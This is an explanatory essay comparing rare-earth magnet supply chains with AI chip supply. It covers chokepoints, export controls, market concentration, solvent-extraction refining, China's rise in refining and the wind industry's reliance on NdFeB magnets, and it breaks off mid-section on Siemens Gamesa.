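# Rare-earth magnets and AI chips: does the neodymium case predict fragile hardware supply?

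## What do rare-earth magnets and AI chips have in common?

Large industries depend on both rare-earth magnets and AI chips, and very few places can make them. China dominates magnet production, while the United States and its partners, above all Taiwan and South Korea, dominate chip production. Governments on both sides have used that position to decide who may buy. China cut exports of rare earths in 2010 and has restricted them again since 2025, and the United States limits sales of AI chips to China. The magnet case has the longer history, so it may offer clues about chips.

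### The two products

A permanent magnet keeps its magnetism indefinitely without outside power. The strongest kind in wide commercial use is an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron (NdFeB). Neodymium is one of the rare earths, seventeen chemically similar metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. Magnet makers usually mix in praseodymium, another rare earth. They often also add a little dysprosium or terbium, which belong to the scarcer heavy rare earths, to keep the magnet strong when it gets hot. Stronger magnets allow smaller, lighter motors and generators, so NdFeB magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial robots, aircraft and weapons. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value.

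Rare earths go through several industrial steps between the mine and the magnet. Refineries separate the mixed rare earths into pure oxides, which is difficult because the metals are chemically similar. Other plants turn the oxides into metal (metallisation), and magnet factories make the alloy and shape it. In 2024 China did 91% of the refining and made 94% of the magnets.

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Both jobs require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and the chip does thousands of them at once. Nvidia's data-centre products are the best-known examples, though Google and Amazon design their own. Buyers want these chips for compute, the processing power available for training and running models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at $34,000.

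Nvidia designs its chips but does not fabricate them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists the specialised inputs: a logic wafer, which performs the core computation; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to supply data as fast as the processor needs it; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading-edge logic. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. One country dominates almost every stage of the magnet supply chain, whereas the chip supply chain depends on several firms in several friendly countries, any of which could stop it.

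### Chokepoints and export controls

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that buyers cannot avoid and that few suppliers control. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) counts a market as a chokepoint only if it meets three tests: one country or a group of close allies must hold a near monopoly, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and the controlling side must be able to do much more harm than it suffers.

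Medical masks failed the test on substitutes. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China kept its output at home, American stores ran out. But masks are cheap and simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95s. Refined rare earths pass this test because plants are expensive and slow to build. They also pass the test on pain. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while the IEA estimates that full Chinese controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production at risk in other countries. That estimate covers whole cars, aircraft and machines, and no likely disruption would stop all of them for a year. Still, it is nearly two thousand times China's export earnings, so rare earths would pass even if the estimate were much too high.

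Governments usually exploit a chokepoint through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Officials can grant licences quickly, slowly or never, and a delay can close a factory even without an outright ban. After China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, some foreign carmakers temporarily cut production or shut plants, even though the licences eventually arrived.

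Export controls can also apply to goods made in other countries. The United States has used its Foreign Direct Product Rule to claim authority over chips manufactured abroad. China announced a similar rule in October 2025. According to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even for goods made outside China if select Chinese-sourced materials made up more than 0.1% of the value. The political scientist Henry Farrell called this a close copy of American practice. Beijing suspended the October measures a month later and has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

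### Weaponized interdependence

Economists and diplomats long expected trade ties to discourage countries from cutting off their customers, since doing so also hurts the seller. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that the United States looked like the hub of many global networks, but they expected other hubs to develop and the imbalance to shrink. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argued that global networks instead tend to grow more lopsided, because newcomers connect where most others have already connected, large operators have lower costs, and the busiest firms learn fastest. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, and governments then discover that they have legal authority over the hubs.

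A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that about 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments. The United States and its European allies, acting together, could both extract information from SWIFT and exclude banks from it. On the internet, the United States could watch much of the world's traffic but had no domestic legal means of ordering American companies to cut other countries out. A state therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can use it. If the hubs lie in several countries, as they do for AI chips, those countries have to agree.

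The theory fits magnets less neatly than banking. Farrell and Newman exclude markets like oil, where many sellers leave no single point of control. Rare-earth refining is also a commodity business, but it has a hub because 91% of it is in one country. Banks join SWIFT because other banks have joined, whereas carmakers buy Chinese magnets because they are cheap and available. A subsidy or a guaranteed price can in principle close a cost gap, but moving thousands of banks to a new network at once is much harder. AI chips fall somewhere in between, since programmers tend to write software for the chips that most other people already use.

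### Two meanings of "fragile"

A supply chain can be fragile in two senses. *Supply fragility* is how much output buyers lose when a dominant supplier stops, whether by choice, on a government's orders or because of an accident. *Control fragility* is how quickly a restriction on access loses its effect through substitution, evasion or bargaining.

When a good is hard to replace, its supply is often more fragile, but restrictions on it last longer. If nobody else can make it for ten years, its buyers are badly exposed to a disruption and a restriction stays effective. If rivals can make it within a year, as with masks, buyers suffer briefly and a government that restricts it would soon lose its leverage. The neodymium case could therefore predict fragile supply of AI hardware without predicting fragile restrictions on it, or the reverse. An American company that buys chips from Taiwan worries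 about an earthquake or a war. A Chinese company worries about a refused licence, and the official in Washington who refuses it worries that the company will find another source.

Time complicates this further, because a restriction gives its target a reason to escape it. Russia began building its own payment system after Western sanctions in 2014, and *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives that as one reason the far harsher financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. The paper also uses language models to analyze company earnings calls and analyst reports, and finds that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by spending more on their own research and development. Control fragility starts with this kind of spending, though the spending may not succeed.

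### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, which comes to 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. American competition authorities generally consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

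If we treat countries as the suppliers in refining, China's 91% share contributes 91² = 8,281 points. The other 9% adds at most 81 points, if one country holds all of it, so the index is between 8,281 and 8,362.

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026. The index by company is 50² + 33² + 18², or about 3,900. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so one government has authority over about 83% of the market, and the index by country is 83² + 18², or about 7,200. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64%, Samsung 15% and Micron 21%, which gives about 4,800 by company and 6,700 by country. Over the year, the market became less concentrated by company but more concentrated in South Korea. Micron is American, so if the South Korean and US governments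 acted together, the index would be 10,000.

The result also depends on how the market is defined. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%, which alone contributes at least 7,225 points. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share at about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025 (about 2,500 points) and over 66% of the computing capacity in use (at least 4,356 points). These figures could all be correct, because they measure different things.

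A more serious problem is that power does not rise in step with the index, even though, as Clayton and colleagues point out, the index began as a measure of the economic power of nations, not firms. When a dominant country's share drops from 95% to 85%, its contribution to the index falls by a fifth, from 9,025 to 7,225. Clayton and colleagues argue that its leverage falls much further, because a target country that had almost no other supplier now has a real alternative. Their earlier paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), concludes that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs. But its main example is finance, where a small rival system can take on new customers quickly, whereas a small rival refinery already running at full capacity cannot. China's 91% share may therefore give it the leverage of a 95% share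 or of an 85% share, depending on how much spare capacity exists elsewhere, which the index does not measure.

Nor does it have a place for substitutes, warehouses, smugglers or revenge.

### Six conditions

Market share is therefore only one of six conditions that decide how fragile a supply or a control is.

| Condition | Effect on supply fragility | Effect on control fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Share: how much of the supply one country, or allies acting together, can withhold | A larger share means a larger loss | A larger share makes the restriction last |
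| Substitutes: other materials, designs or products that do the same job | Good substitutes reduce the loss | Good substitutes wear the restriction down |
| Stocks: what buyers already hold | Stocks postpone the loss | Stocks give the target time to find a way round |
| Replacement time: how long other producers need to supply what the dominant one supplied | A long wait prolongs the loss | A long wait makes the restriction last |
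| Enforceability: whether officials can detect and stop forbidden sales | Strict enforcement deepens the target's loss | Leaks wear the restriction down |
| Retaliation: what the target can withhold in return | A counter-move can start a shortage of some other good | A strong counter-move can force a retreat |

Rare earths are better suited to stockpiling than AI chips. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a stockpile covering a year of exposed magnet rare-earth imports, for all countries outside China, at around $200 million, and the oxides in it would be as useful at the end of the year as at the start. Stored chips fall behind newer ones. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its flagship of 2016, an improvement of about 60% a year. According to Epoch AI, total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace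 held, a country with 10% of the world's compute that could buy no more chips would have about 3% a year later, even if it lost none of its machines.

Enforcement also differs. A licensing office can stop a crate of magnets at a port more easily than it can track small amounts of dysprosium through a foreign motor factory, and the IEA noted soon after China announced the 0.1% rule that its enforcement remained uncertain. Chips are easier to identify, but a customer in another country can rent their computing power without moving the chips.

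Retaliation links the two supply chains. When the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025, Beijing shut out American products and threatened the supply of rare earths that American carmakers and weapons makers rely on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*, this pressure persuaded Washington to roll back its tariffs and narrow some of its proposed export restrictions.

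## Why does China refine nine-tenths of magnet rare earths?

Geology explains only part of China's position. The country has about 44 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves, roughly half of the world total, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. In 2024 it mined 60% of the four magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium), but did 91% of the refining and made 94% of the magnets. In 2005, by the IEA's count, it made only about half of the world's sintered magnets, the strongest kind. Japan made nearly all the rest that year, but about 5% of the total in 2024.

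China's share therefore rises at each stage after mining. Ore matters less than the processing that follows. Brazil has 23% of the world's reserves but no plant on the IEA's list of notable refiners outside China, which are in Malaysia, the United States, Viet Nam, France and Estonia.

### From ore to mixed rare earths

Rare earths come out of the ground together. More than 200 minerals contain them, but mines rely on a handful. Bastnaesite, the main ore at Mountain Pass in California and a major one at Bayan Obo in northern China, is rich in the light rare earths lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium. Monazite, mined at Bayan Obo and at Mount Weld in Australia, has a similar mix but also contains thorium and some uranium, both radioactive. Dysprosium and terbium come mostly from clays in southern China and neighbouring Myanmar, where weathering has left rare-earth ions attached to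 the clay's surface.

Rare earths make up only a small percentage of hard-rock ore. Mines crush and mill the ore, which takes a large share of their energy, and then separate out the rare-earth minerals using froth, gravity or magnets. In the resulting concentrate, the metals are still bound in mineral crystals. Chemical plants break down the crystals with strong acid or alkali, dissolve the rare earths, remove impurities and precipitate a mixed carbonate or oxalate, a stable powder that can be shipped long distances. The chemistry is fairly simple, but the waste is a serious problem because the residues contain thorium and uranium and must be managed for a very long time.

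Clays need neither crushing nor cracking. Miners wash the rare earths out with a solution, either in heaps or by pumping it into the hillside. This is cheap and needs little equipment, but it can leave acidic, contaminated water in the soil long after mining ends.

Clay mining also shows that a country gains little from ore alone. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, but for decades it has sent the raw material to China for refining.

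### Why separation takes so many steps

A refinery starts with a powder that contains a dozen or more metals with nearly identical chemistry. Rare-earth atoms differ mainly in the number of electrons in an inner shell, and those electrons take no part in chemical bonds. In water, nearly all the metals form ions with the same charge, so these ions differ only in size. They get slightly smaller from one element to the next because the charge of the nucleus increases and pulls the electrons closer. *Separation of Adjacent Rare Earth Elements Using Solvent Extraction* (Lyon, 2016) lists a radius of 1.013 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for praseodymium and 0.995 for neodymium, a difference of less than 2%.

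Refineries use this difference in a process called solvent extraction. They dissolve the powder in acid and stir the solution with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a molecule that binds metal ions and carries them into the oil. The oil floats to the top. Smaller ions bind a little more strongly, so the oil picks up slightly more neodymium than praseodymium. Lyon, a chemical engineer, tried this on an equal mixture of the two with PC88A, the extractant that most refineries use. One round of stirring moved 39.7% of the neodymium and 29.4% of the praseodymium into the oil. The metal in the oil was then about 57% neodymium, up from 50%.

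The separation factor measures how well the process separates neodymium from praseodymium. It is the ratio of neodymium's concentration in the oil to its concentration in the water, divided by the same ratio for praseodymium. A factor of 1 would mean no separation. Lyon measured 1.57 to 1.59 at low acidity, in line with the 1.5 to 1.6 in earlier literature. At higher acidity the factor rose to 1.86, but the oil took up only about 4% of the neodymium.

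Since one round achieves so little, refineries repeat it in a long chain of tanks, or stages, with the oil flowing one way and the water the other. At best, each stage multiplies the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by the separation factor. That gives a formula which chemical engineers first used for distillation:

N = ln[(purity ratio of product) × (purity ratio of residue)] / ln(separation factor)

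Here N is the minimum number of stages and ln is the natural logarithm. A purity ratio is the amount of the wanted metal for each unit of the unwanted one, so neodymium of 99.9% purity has a ratio of 999. If the praseodymium left behind is also 99.9% pure, its ratio is 999 too. Their product is 998,001, so the chain has to change the ratio of the two metals about a millionfold. With a separation factor of 1.5, N is 13.81 divided by 0.405, or about 34. With Lyon's measured factor, N is about 30.

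A more selective extractant would shorten the chain, but a refinery also needs one that can hold a lot of rare earths. Chemists at Lomonosov Moscow State University tested three others in *Solvent Extraction of Didymium by TBP, Aliquat 336 and HDEHP* (2020). HDEHP's selectivity never exceeded 1.3, which would raise the minimum to 53 stages. Aliquat 336 reached about 2, which would cut the minimum to 20, but a litre of the liquid held only 7 to 10 grams of rare earths, so a plant would need much more of it. The chemists recommended TBP, which reached 1.4 to 1.5 and can hold more than 100 grams per litre.

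Real plants need far more stages than the formula gives, because it assumes that the refinery draws off no product and that the liquids in every tank reach equilibrium. Zulkifli, Shoparwe and colleagues (2027), in *Flowsheet Design and Modelling for High Purity Praseodymium and Neodymium*, simulated a plant for Malaysian clay with a separation factor of 1.70 and a target of 99.99% purity. The formula gives a minimum of 35 stages, but the simulated plant needed 62. Its easiest split, between groups of metals, took 16 stages.

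Those 62 stages separate only two metals. Ahmat and Yunus (2025), in *Modelling the Selective Recovery of Praseodymium, Neodymium, Terbium, and Dysprosium*, calculate that a plant recovering all four magnet rare earths at 99.99% purity would need 379 stages to produce about 56 tonnes a year. The world uses roughly 90,000 tonnes a year. Isolating terbium and dysprosium from the other heavy rare earths accounts for 261 of these stages. The total may be too high, because for the heavy metals the model relies on a published table for PC88A (under another trade name) that gives a separation factor of only 1.10 for neodymium and praseodymium, far below what Lyon measured. But the order of magnitude is right, since Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions*, also put the number of stages at up to hundreds.

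Magnet makers don't need the hardest of these separations, neodymium from praseodymium. The two metals do much the same job in a magnet, and refineries often sell them together as a mixed oxide called didymium. According to Lyon, some finished magnets contain neodymium of only 96% purity. Cerium is easier to remove because it can lose a fourth electron, which changes its chemistry enough for refineries to extract it early. Samarium is also easier to separate because promethium, the element between it and neodymium, is absent from natural ores. A refinery that serves only magnet makers can therefore leave out the neodymium-praseodymium circuit, one of its most demanding, but it still needs the circuits for dysprosium and terbium.

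Running the chain is also hard. Each rare-earth ion that enters the oil releases three hydrogen ions into the water, and the extra acid pushes the metal back out. When Lyon raised the starting acidity of a dilute neodymium solution from 0.01 to 0.3 moles per litre, the share that went into the oil fell from 99% to 3%. Refineries counter this by first treating the extractant with sodium hydroxide or ammonia, which is one of their largest chemical costs and creates polluted waste water. A change at one end can take hours to pass through the tanks, and a long chain may need days or weeks to stabilise after startup.

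Engineers learn to manage all this on the job. Lyon found plenty of published work on the chemistry but very little on how to design or run a plant, because companies guard those details. A newcomer can buy the same extractant as a Chinese refinery and still spend years learning to use it.

### From oxide to magnet

Refineries produce pure oxides, which are good enough for catalysts, glass and ceramics, but magnets need metal. To make it, plants usually dissolve the oxide in molten salt and pass an electric current through it, or heat it with a more reactive metal such as calcium. This step, called metallisation, takes a lot of energy because rare earths bind tightly to oxygen, and even small impurities spoil the magnet. Outside China, it is one of the scarcest steps in the supply chain.

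Alloy makers then melt the metal with iron and boron and cast it into thin flakes (strip casting). They mill the flakes into a powder that they must keep away from oxygen because it is fine enough to catch fire in air. To make a sintered magnet, the factory presses the powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains, then heats the block until the grains fuse without fully melting. It then cuts the block to shape, coats it against rust and magnetises it. Cutting wastes a lot of material, and factory scrap supplies most of the rare earths that recyclers recover today. Most of that scrap is in China because most magnet factories are there.

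Manufacturers can also mix the powder with plastic and mould it. These bonded magnets are weaker but cheaper and easier to shape, and appliances use a lot of them. China's share of bonded magnets rose from about 45% two decades ago to 80% in 2024.

Up to the metal stage, rare earths trade like other commodities, and a buyer can take neodymium oxide from any refinery that meets the specification. Magnet makers, however, tailor the shape, strength and heat resistance of their magnets to each customer's motor, so a carmaker that wants to change suppliers has to test the new magnet in its own design first.

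Heat makes an NdFeB magnet easier to demagnetise, which is a problem inside a car motor. The traditional remedy is to melt dysprosium or terbium into the alloy, which spreads the added metal through every grain. This works, but it is expensive and slightly weakens the magnet.

Grain boundary diffusion uses much less dysprosium or terbium. The factory coats a finished magnet with a compound of either metal and heats it again, below the temperature at which the grains fused. The metal seeps along the boundaries between the grains and enters only their outer layer. Demagnetisation usually begins there, so treating this thin layer provides most of the protection, and the core of each grain keeps its full magnetic strength. The metal travels only a few millimetres into the magnet, though, so the method suits thin magnets better. It also needs special equipment, which few companies outside China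 make.

Factories that use this method are less exposed to a shortage of heavy rare earths because they can make more magnets from each kilogram of dysprosium. They are still exposed, since a motor that needs even a little dysprosium cannot run hot without it.

### The co-product problem

Miners cannot choose which rare earths they dig up. Cerium and lanthanum make up almost half of the tonnage that the world uses, mostly for catalysts, glass polishing and ceramics. The four magnet metals account for about the same tonnage but 96% of the value. In 2024 the whole market was about 194,000 tonnes, worth $6.4 billion, so the magnet metals sold for an average of about $63 a kilogram and the rest sold for less than $3.

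If carmakers want 10% more neodymium, mines also have to produce more cerium and lanthanum, whether or not anyone wants them. The prices of those metals then fall further, and neodymium sales have to cover an even larger share of the mine's costs. The IEA calls this the "basket problem". Supply of any single rare earth responds poorly to its own price because miners care about the value of the whole basket.

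Refineries have this problem too, because they have to buy acid and alkali to process the unwanted metals, such as cerium, and then sell, store or throw away those metals. A Chinese refinery is more likely to find a buyer because it has a large industrial economy around it. A new refinery elsewhere may have to count its cerium as a cost.

Bayan Obo, the world's largest rare-earth mine, has a large cost advantage over other rare-earth mines because it is also an iron mine. A steelmaker in the nearby city of Baotou has worked it for iron since the 1950s. The rare earths were dug up along with the iron ore, so revenue from steel covered much of the cost of digging. Mountain Pass has no iron business to help cover its costs.

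### How China took the lead

Other countries dominated rare earths before China. Germany produced 95% of the world's output before 1950, according to *Trends and progress of the theory of countercurrent extraction* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). The United States then developed ion exchange, which passes the dissolved metals through beads of resin and gives a much purer product but is expensive. From the 1960s Mountain Pass supplied much of the world, helped by demand for europium, the rare earth used to make red in colour televisions.

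Chinese chemists had been working on solvent extraction since the 1950s, and they made yttrium oxide of 99.99% purity without the expensive resin. The larger step came in the 1970s, when Xu Guangxian of Peking University worked out a theory of how rare earths move through a long chain of tanks. Before building a plant, engineers could now use the separation factors to calculate, on paper and later on computers, how many stages it needed and how much oil and acid to run through it. Ahmat and Yunus still use Xu's equations.

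Chinese output then grew so much that the industry abroad called it the "China Impact". *Rare Earth Research and Industry in China* (Zhu, Ye and Huang, 2014), an interview with Xu about these years, also covers the trouble that a lack of patent protection caused the Chinese industry. The lack of protection probably made the methods spread faster, since a factory could copy a design without paying for it. Liao and colleagues work on the theory themselves, so they may give science more credit than it deserves.

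Weak environmental rules also made waste disposal cheaper, which gave Chinese producers an advantage at the most polluting stages of production. The IEA still lists stricter environmental requirements among the reasons projects elsewhere cost more, along with smaller scale, more expensive inputs and slow permits, but it does not say how much each adds. China also had many illegal mines, which did a lot of damage, and in 2025 the government set up a national tracking system partly to get rid of them.

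Mountain Pass stopped mining in 2002, after Chinese supply had driven prices down and the mine had problems with its waste, including leaks of contaminated water. The United States lost its only large rare-earth mine and many of the people who knew how to run one.

State support helped too, although it is hard to say how much. The government has long given rare-earth companies cheap energy, favourable access to land and research grants. In 2006 it began to manage mining through quotas, which at first protected the clays that contain heavy rare earths. Quotas limit output, so they cannot explain why China came to produce so much. But by the time China restricted its exports in 2010, they had given officials a way to control an industry that had grown up with many separate producers.

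The government has since tightened that control. After 2016 it concentrated the quotas in six state-owned groups, and by February 2024 only two were left. China Rare Earth Group now has the entire quota for mining the clays, and it shares the quota for light rare earths with Northern Rare Earth Group.

The biggest advantage of magnet makers in China was being close to their customers. China was becoming the largest maker of electric cars, and each electric motor needs 2 to 4 kilograms of NdFeB magnets, while a conventional car uses only a few hundred grams. Magnet makers in China could also buy metal from nearby refineries and order furnaces, grinders and presses from local suppliers, and their large factories lowered costs. Cheap ore and lax rules do not explain China's lead in magnets, because separation and refining are much dirtier than magnet making, and Japan had the technology and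 half the market in 2005. Japanese firms kept mainly the advanced, high-performance end of the market.

Magnet factories then gave refineries a large and steady market. This justified bigger refineries, which made metal cheaper for the magnet factories. China now accounts for nearly 60% of world demand for magnet rare earths.

Mining seems to have been the easiest stage for other countries to win back. Lyon put China's share of the world's rare-earth supply at more than 90% in 2016, and the IEA put its share of mining at 60% in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable because Lyon counted all the rare earths and the IEA only the four used in magnets. Even so, new mines opened abroad while China's share of refining stayed at 91%. A company that builds a refinery outside China still needs one firm to turn its oxide into metal and another to make the metal into magnets, and most firms that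 do either are Chinese.

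## How much do wind turbines depend on rare-earth magnets?

Manufacturers usually build onshore wind turbines without rare-earth magnets, but all the offshore turbines installed in 2023 had NdFeB magnets in their generators. China makes nearly all such magnets. The damage from a cut in Chinese supply would therefore depend on which turbines the industry is building and whether it could switch designs in time.

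### Generators with and without magnets

A generator produces current by moving a magnetic field past coils of copper wire. In a wind turbine, the field usually comes from the rotor, the part that turns, and the coils sit in a fixed ring around it. The rotor can use permanent magnets or electromagnets, which are coils that become magnetic when a current runs through them.

Designers also have to decide how fast the generator's rotor should turn. Power is torque multiplied by speed, and the blades of a large offshore turbine make only about 8 to 15 revolutions a minute. At 8 revolutions a minute, a 15 MW turbine has a torque of about 18 million newton-metres. In a direct-drive turbine, the blades turn the rotor directly, so the generator has to be very wide, with many magnets around its edge. A gearbox makes the rotor turn faster than the blades, so a much smaller generator can produce the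 same power.

But gearboxes waste some energy and break down, as *A UK foresight study of materials in decarbonisation technologies* points out (Petavratzi, Josso and colleagues, 2024). A technician can drive to a broken gearbox on land, but repairs at sea require a ship and good weather, so many offshore operators would rather pay for more magnets.

A direct-drive turbine with electromagnets needs neither a gearbox nor rare-earth magnets, but it is heavy. The German manufacturer Enercon has mass-produced robust, efficient turbines of this kind since the early 1990s. Permanent-magnet generators of similar power are at least 20% lighter, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Windfall* (2026), a British study of magnet recovery. Weight is a bigger problem at sea, especially on a floating platform, and Hieke and Geller (2025), in *Wind Supply Chains*, treat electromagnet designs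 as unavailable there.

Most turbines on land combine a gearbox with an induction generator, in which currents in copper produce the rotor's magnetic field. In the most common kind, the doubly fed generator, a power supply feeds current into coils on the rotor. These machines are cheap and proven, and they work well in changing wind speeds.

The table combines material-use estimates from *Wind Energy in the European Union* (Tapoglou, Mc Govern and colleagues, 2025) with 2023 market shares from Hieke and Geller.

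| Generator | Neodymium (kg per MW) | Dysprosium (kg per MW) | Copper (kg per MW) | Share on land | Share at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drive, permanent magnets | 180 | 17 | 2,200–4,600 | 1% | 60% |
| Gearbox, permanent magnets | 50 | 4 | 900 | 35% | 40% |
| Gearbox, doubly fed induction | 12 | 2 | 800–1,900 | 46% | – |
| Gearbox, simple induction | 7–34 | 1–4.7 | 850 | 14% | – |
| Direct drive, electromagnets | none in the rotor | none in the rotor | 5,700 | 4% | – |

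The neodymium in turbines with induction generators probably sits in small motors elsewhere in the machine.

Hieke and Geller expect the geared design with magnets to grow from 35% of new onshore turbines to about 50% in 2050, because it is efficient and uses fairly little rare earth. They expect its offshore share to fall to 10% because of maintenance problems. They think generators with superconducting coils, which carry current without resistance when very cold, could take a quarter of the offshore market by 2050.

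Recent installations and orders do not fit the offshore forecast. Large offshore turbines made by the Danish manufacturer Vestas have gearboxes, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre. Vestas had installed more than 100 of its 15 MW turbines by June 2026, and the German utility RWE has agreed to buy another 184 for two wind farms off England.

*Europe invested €45bn in new wind energy in 2025*, published by the industry lobby group WindEurope, reports that Europe built 19.1 GW of wind capacity that year, 90% of it on land. If the 2023 mix of generators still applied, all 1.9 GW built at sea and about 6 GW of the capacity built on land relied on permanent magnets, about 8 GW in total. A complete halt in magnet deliveries would have put those 8 GW at risk. Offshore developers had no alternative to magnets, while developers on land could have switched to induction machines, though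 many would have had to redesign their projects.

Existing turbines would have kept running, because their magnets lose very little strength over their working lives. A magnet shortage slows the growth of wind power, whereas a gas shortage can shut down existing power stations.

### What the magnets in one turbine cost

Anne-Marie Sylvestre, a consultant who used to work for the Australian rare-earth producer Lynas, gives a conservative estimate in Fastmarkets' *Offshore wind industry in need of rare earth magnets*. She puts consumption at 220 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide per gigawatt offshore, or 220 kg per megawatt. A 15 MW turbine would need

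15 MW × 220 kg = 3,300 kg of oxide.

At $110 a kilogram, the minimum price that the US government has guaranteed to the owner of Mountain Pass, the oxide is worth $363,000.

This weight agrees with other estimates. About a seventh of the oxide's weight is oxygen, so 3.3 tonnes of it contain about 2.8 tonnes of metal. Adamas Intelligence, in *15 MW magnet-class turbines are scaling in Europe, Japan*, estimates that a 15 MW turbine contains roughly 3 tonnes of rare earths. The figures from Tapoglou and colleagues, 180 kg of neodymium and 35 kg of praseodymium per megawatt, give 3.2 tonnes for a turbine of that size.

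However, Adamas Intelligence gives its 3-tonne figure for the Vestas turbine, which it describes as direct-drive. If the National Engineering Policy Centre is right that Vestas uses a gearbox, that turbine needs only about 0.8 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium. The 3-tonne figure would then fit a direct-drive turbine like Siemens Gamesa's 14 MW model.

Tapoglou and colleagues put the cost of building offshore wind in 2024 at $2,852 per kilowatt, or about $43 million for 15 MW. The oxide accounts for less than 1% of that total, which covers more than the turbine. If the turbine is a third of the total, the oxide makes up about 2.5% of the turbine's price.

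A shortage of an input this cheap can still stop production of the whole turbine, because a rotor designed for permanent magnets produces no magnetic field without them. If the oxide cost ten times as much, the bill would be $3.6 million, about 8% of the project's cost. Many developers would pay that rather than leave a wind farm half built, so a supplier can do far more damage by refusing to deliver than by raising its price.

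The wind industry also buys too little to have much influence over suppliers. Rare-earth prices soared in 2011, but that October the industry's European lobby, now called WindEurope, played down the problem. EWEA (2011), as the lobby's report is cited, forecast that European wind power would use only 1% of the world's neodymium and dysprosium in the 2020s. The forecast was good for neodymium. Assuming the 2023 mix of generators, the turbines that Europe built in 2025 needed roughly 700 tonnes, and Fastmarkets puts world consumption at about 60,000 tonnes a year. But a low share of demand does not protect a buyer with only one source of supply. It may even make things worse, because companies that build magnet plants outside China will look first to larger customers, such as carmakers.

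### Dysprosium, terbium and export licences

China's export controls of April 2025 cover dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium or praseodymium, so a turbine magnet needs a Chinese licence if it contains either of the first two metals. Tapoglou and colleagues estimate that both types of turbine with magnet generators use them, with about 17 kg of dysprosium and 7 kg of terbium per megawatt in a direct-drive turbine and about 4 kg and 1 kg in a geared one.

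The small amounts of dysprosium and terbium in a turbine's magnets can cost more than all the neodymium. A 15 MW direct-drive turbine would contain about 255 kg of dysprosium and 105 kg of terbium. On 30 June 2026, S&P Global priced dysprosium oxide delivered to North America at $2,100 a kilogram and terbium oxide at $4,800. At those prices the two metals would cost just over $1 million, nearly three times as much as the neodymium and praseodymium. European manufacturers that buy finished magnets from China probably pay much less, since the magnet makers buy their dysprosium domestically.

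Newer turbines may also contain less of both metals. According to Windfakten, an Austrian wind-energy information site, the dysprosium content of turbine magnets fell from 2–4% to about 1–1.5% after the 2011 price spike. Turbine magnets run cooler than those in car motors, so they need less protection from heat, and the National Engineering Policy Centre notes that some newer grades of magnet contain no heavy rare earths. The price spike seems to have changed the composition of the magnets more than the design of the turbines. In 2018, all new offshore turbines in the EU and 34% of new onshore ones still had permanent magnets.

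The licence delays that hit carmakers in the spring of 2025 did not affect the wind industry's supply of neodymium, according to Reuters' *Siemens Gamesa Talks European Production with Chinese Rare Earth Suppliers*, published that June. This is unsurprising, since neodymium was not on China's list, and it does not show that magnets containing dysprosium arrived on time. Turbine makers probably had more slack, because they plan deliveries years ahead, while car factories keep few parts in stock.

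China may be able to hurt European turbine makers by exporting cheap turbines, without holding back magnets. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, finds that Beijing encourages exports of finished products that contain rare earths. In wind, those products are turbines. Among the world's ten largest turbine makers, Chinese companies had 72% of the market in 2024 and European companies 21%, mostly because China builds so many turbines at home. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese onshore turbines sold abroad for about 25% less than European and American ones.

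### Siemens Gamesa looks for other suppliers

Siemens Gamesa, the largest maker of offshore turbines, is the most exposed of the European manufacturers because its big offshore machines are direct-drive. In 2023 its chief executive, Jochen Eickholt, said the company was nearly 100% dependent on China for rare earths and permanent magnets. Steitz, in *Siemens Gamesa to cut reliance on China for rare earths, permanent magnets*, reported that Eickholt was willing to offer customers a more diverse supply chain, but that this could add a few percentage points to the price.

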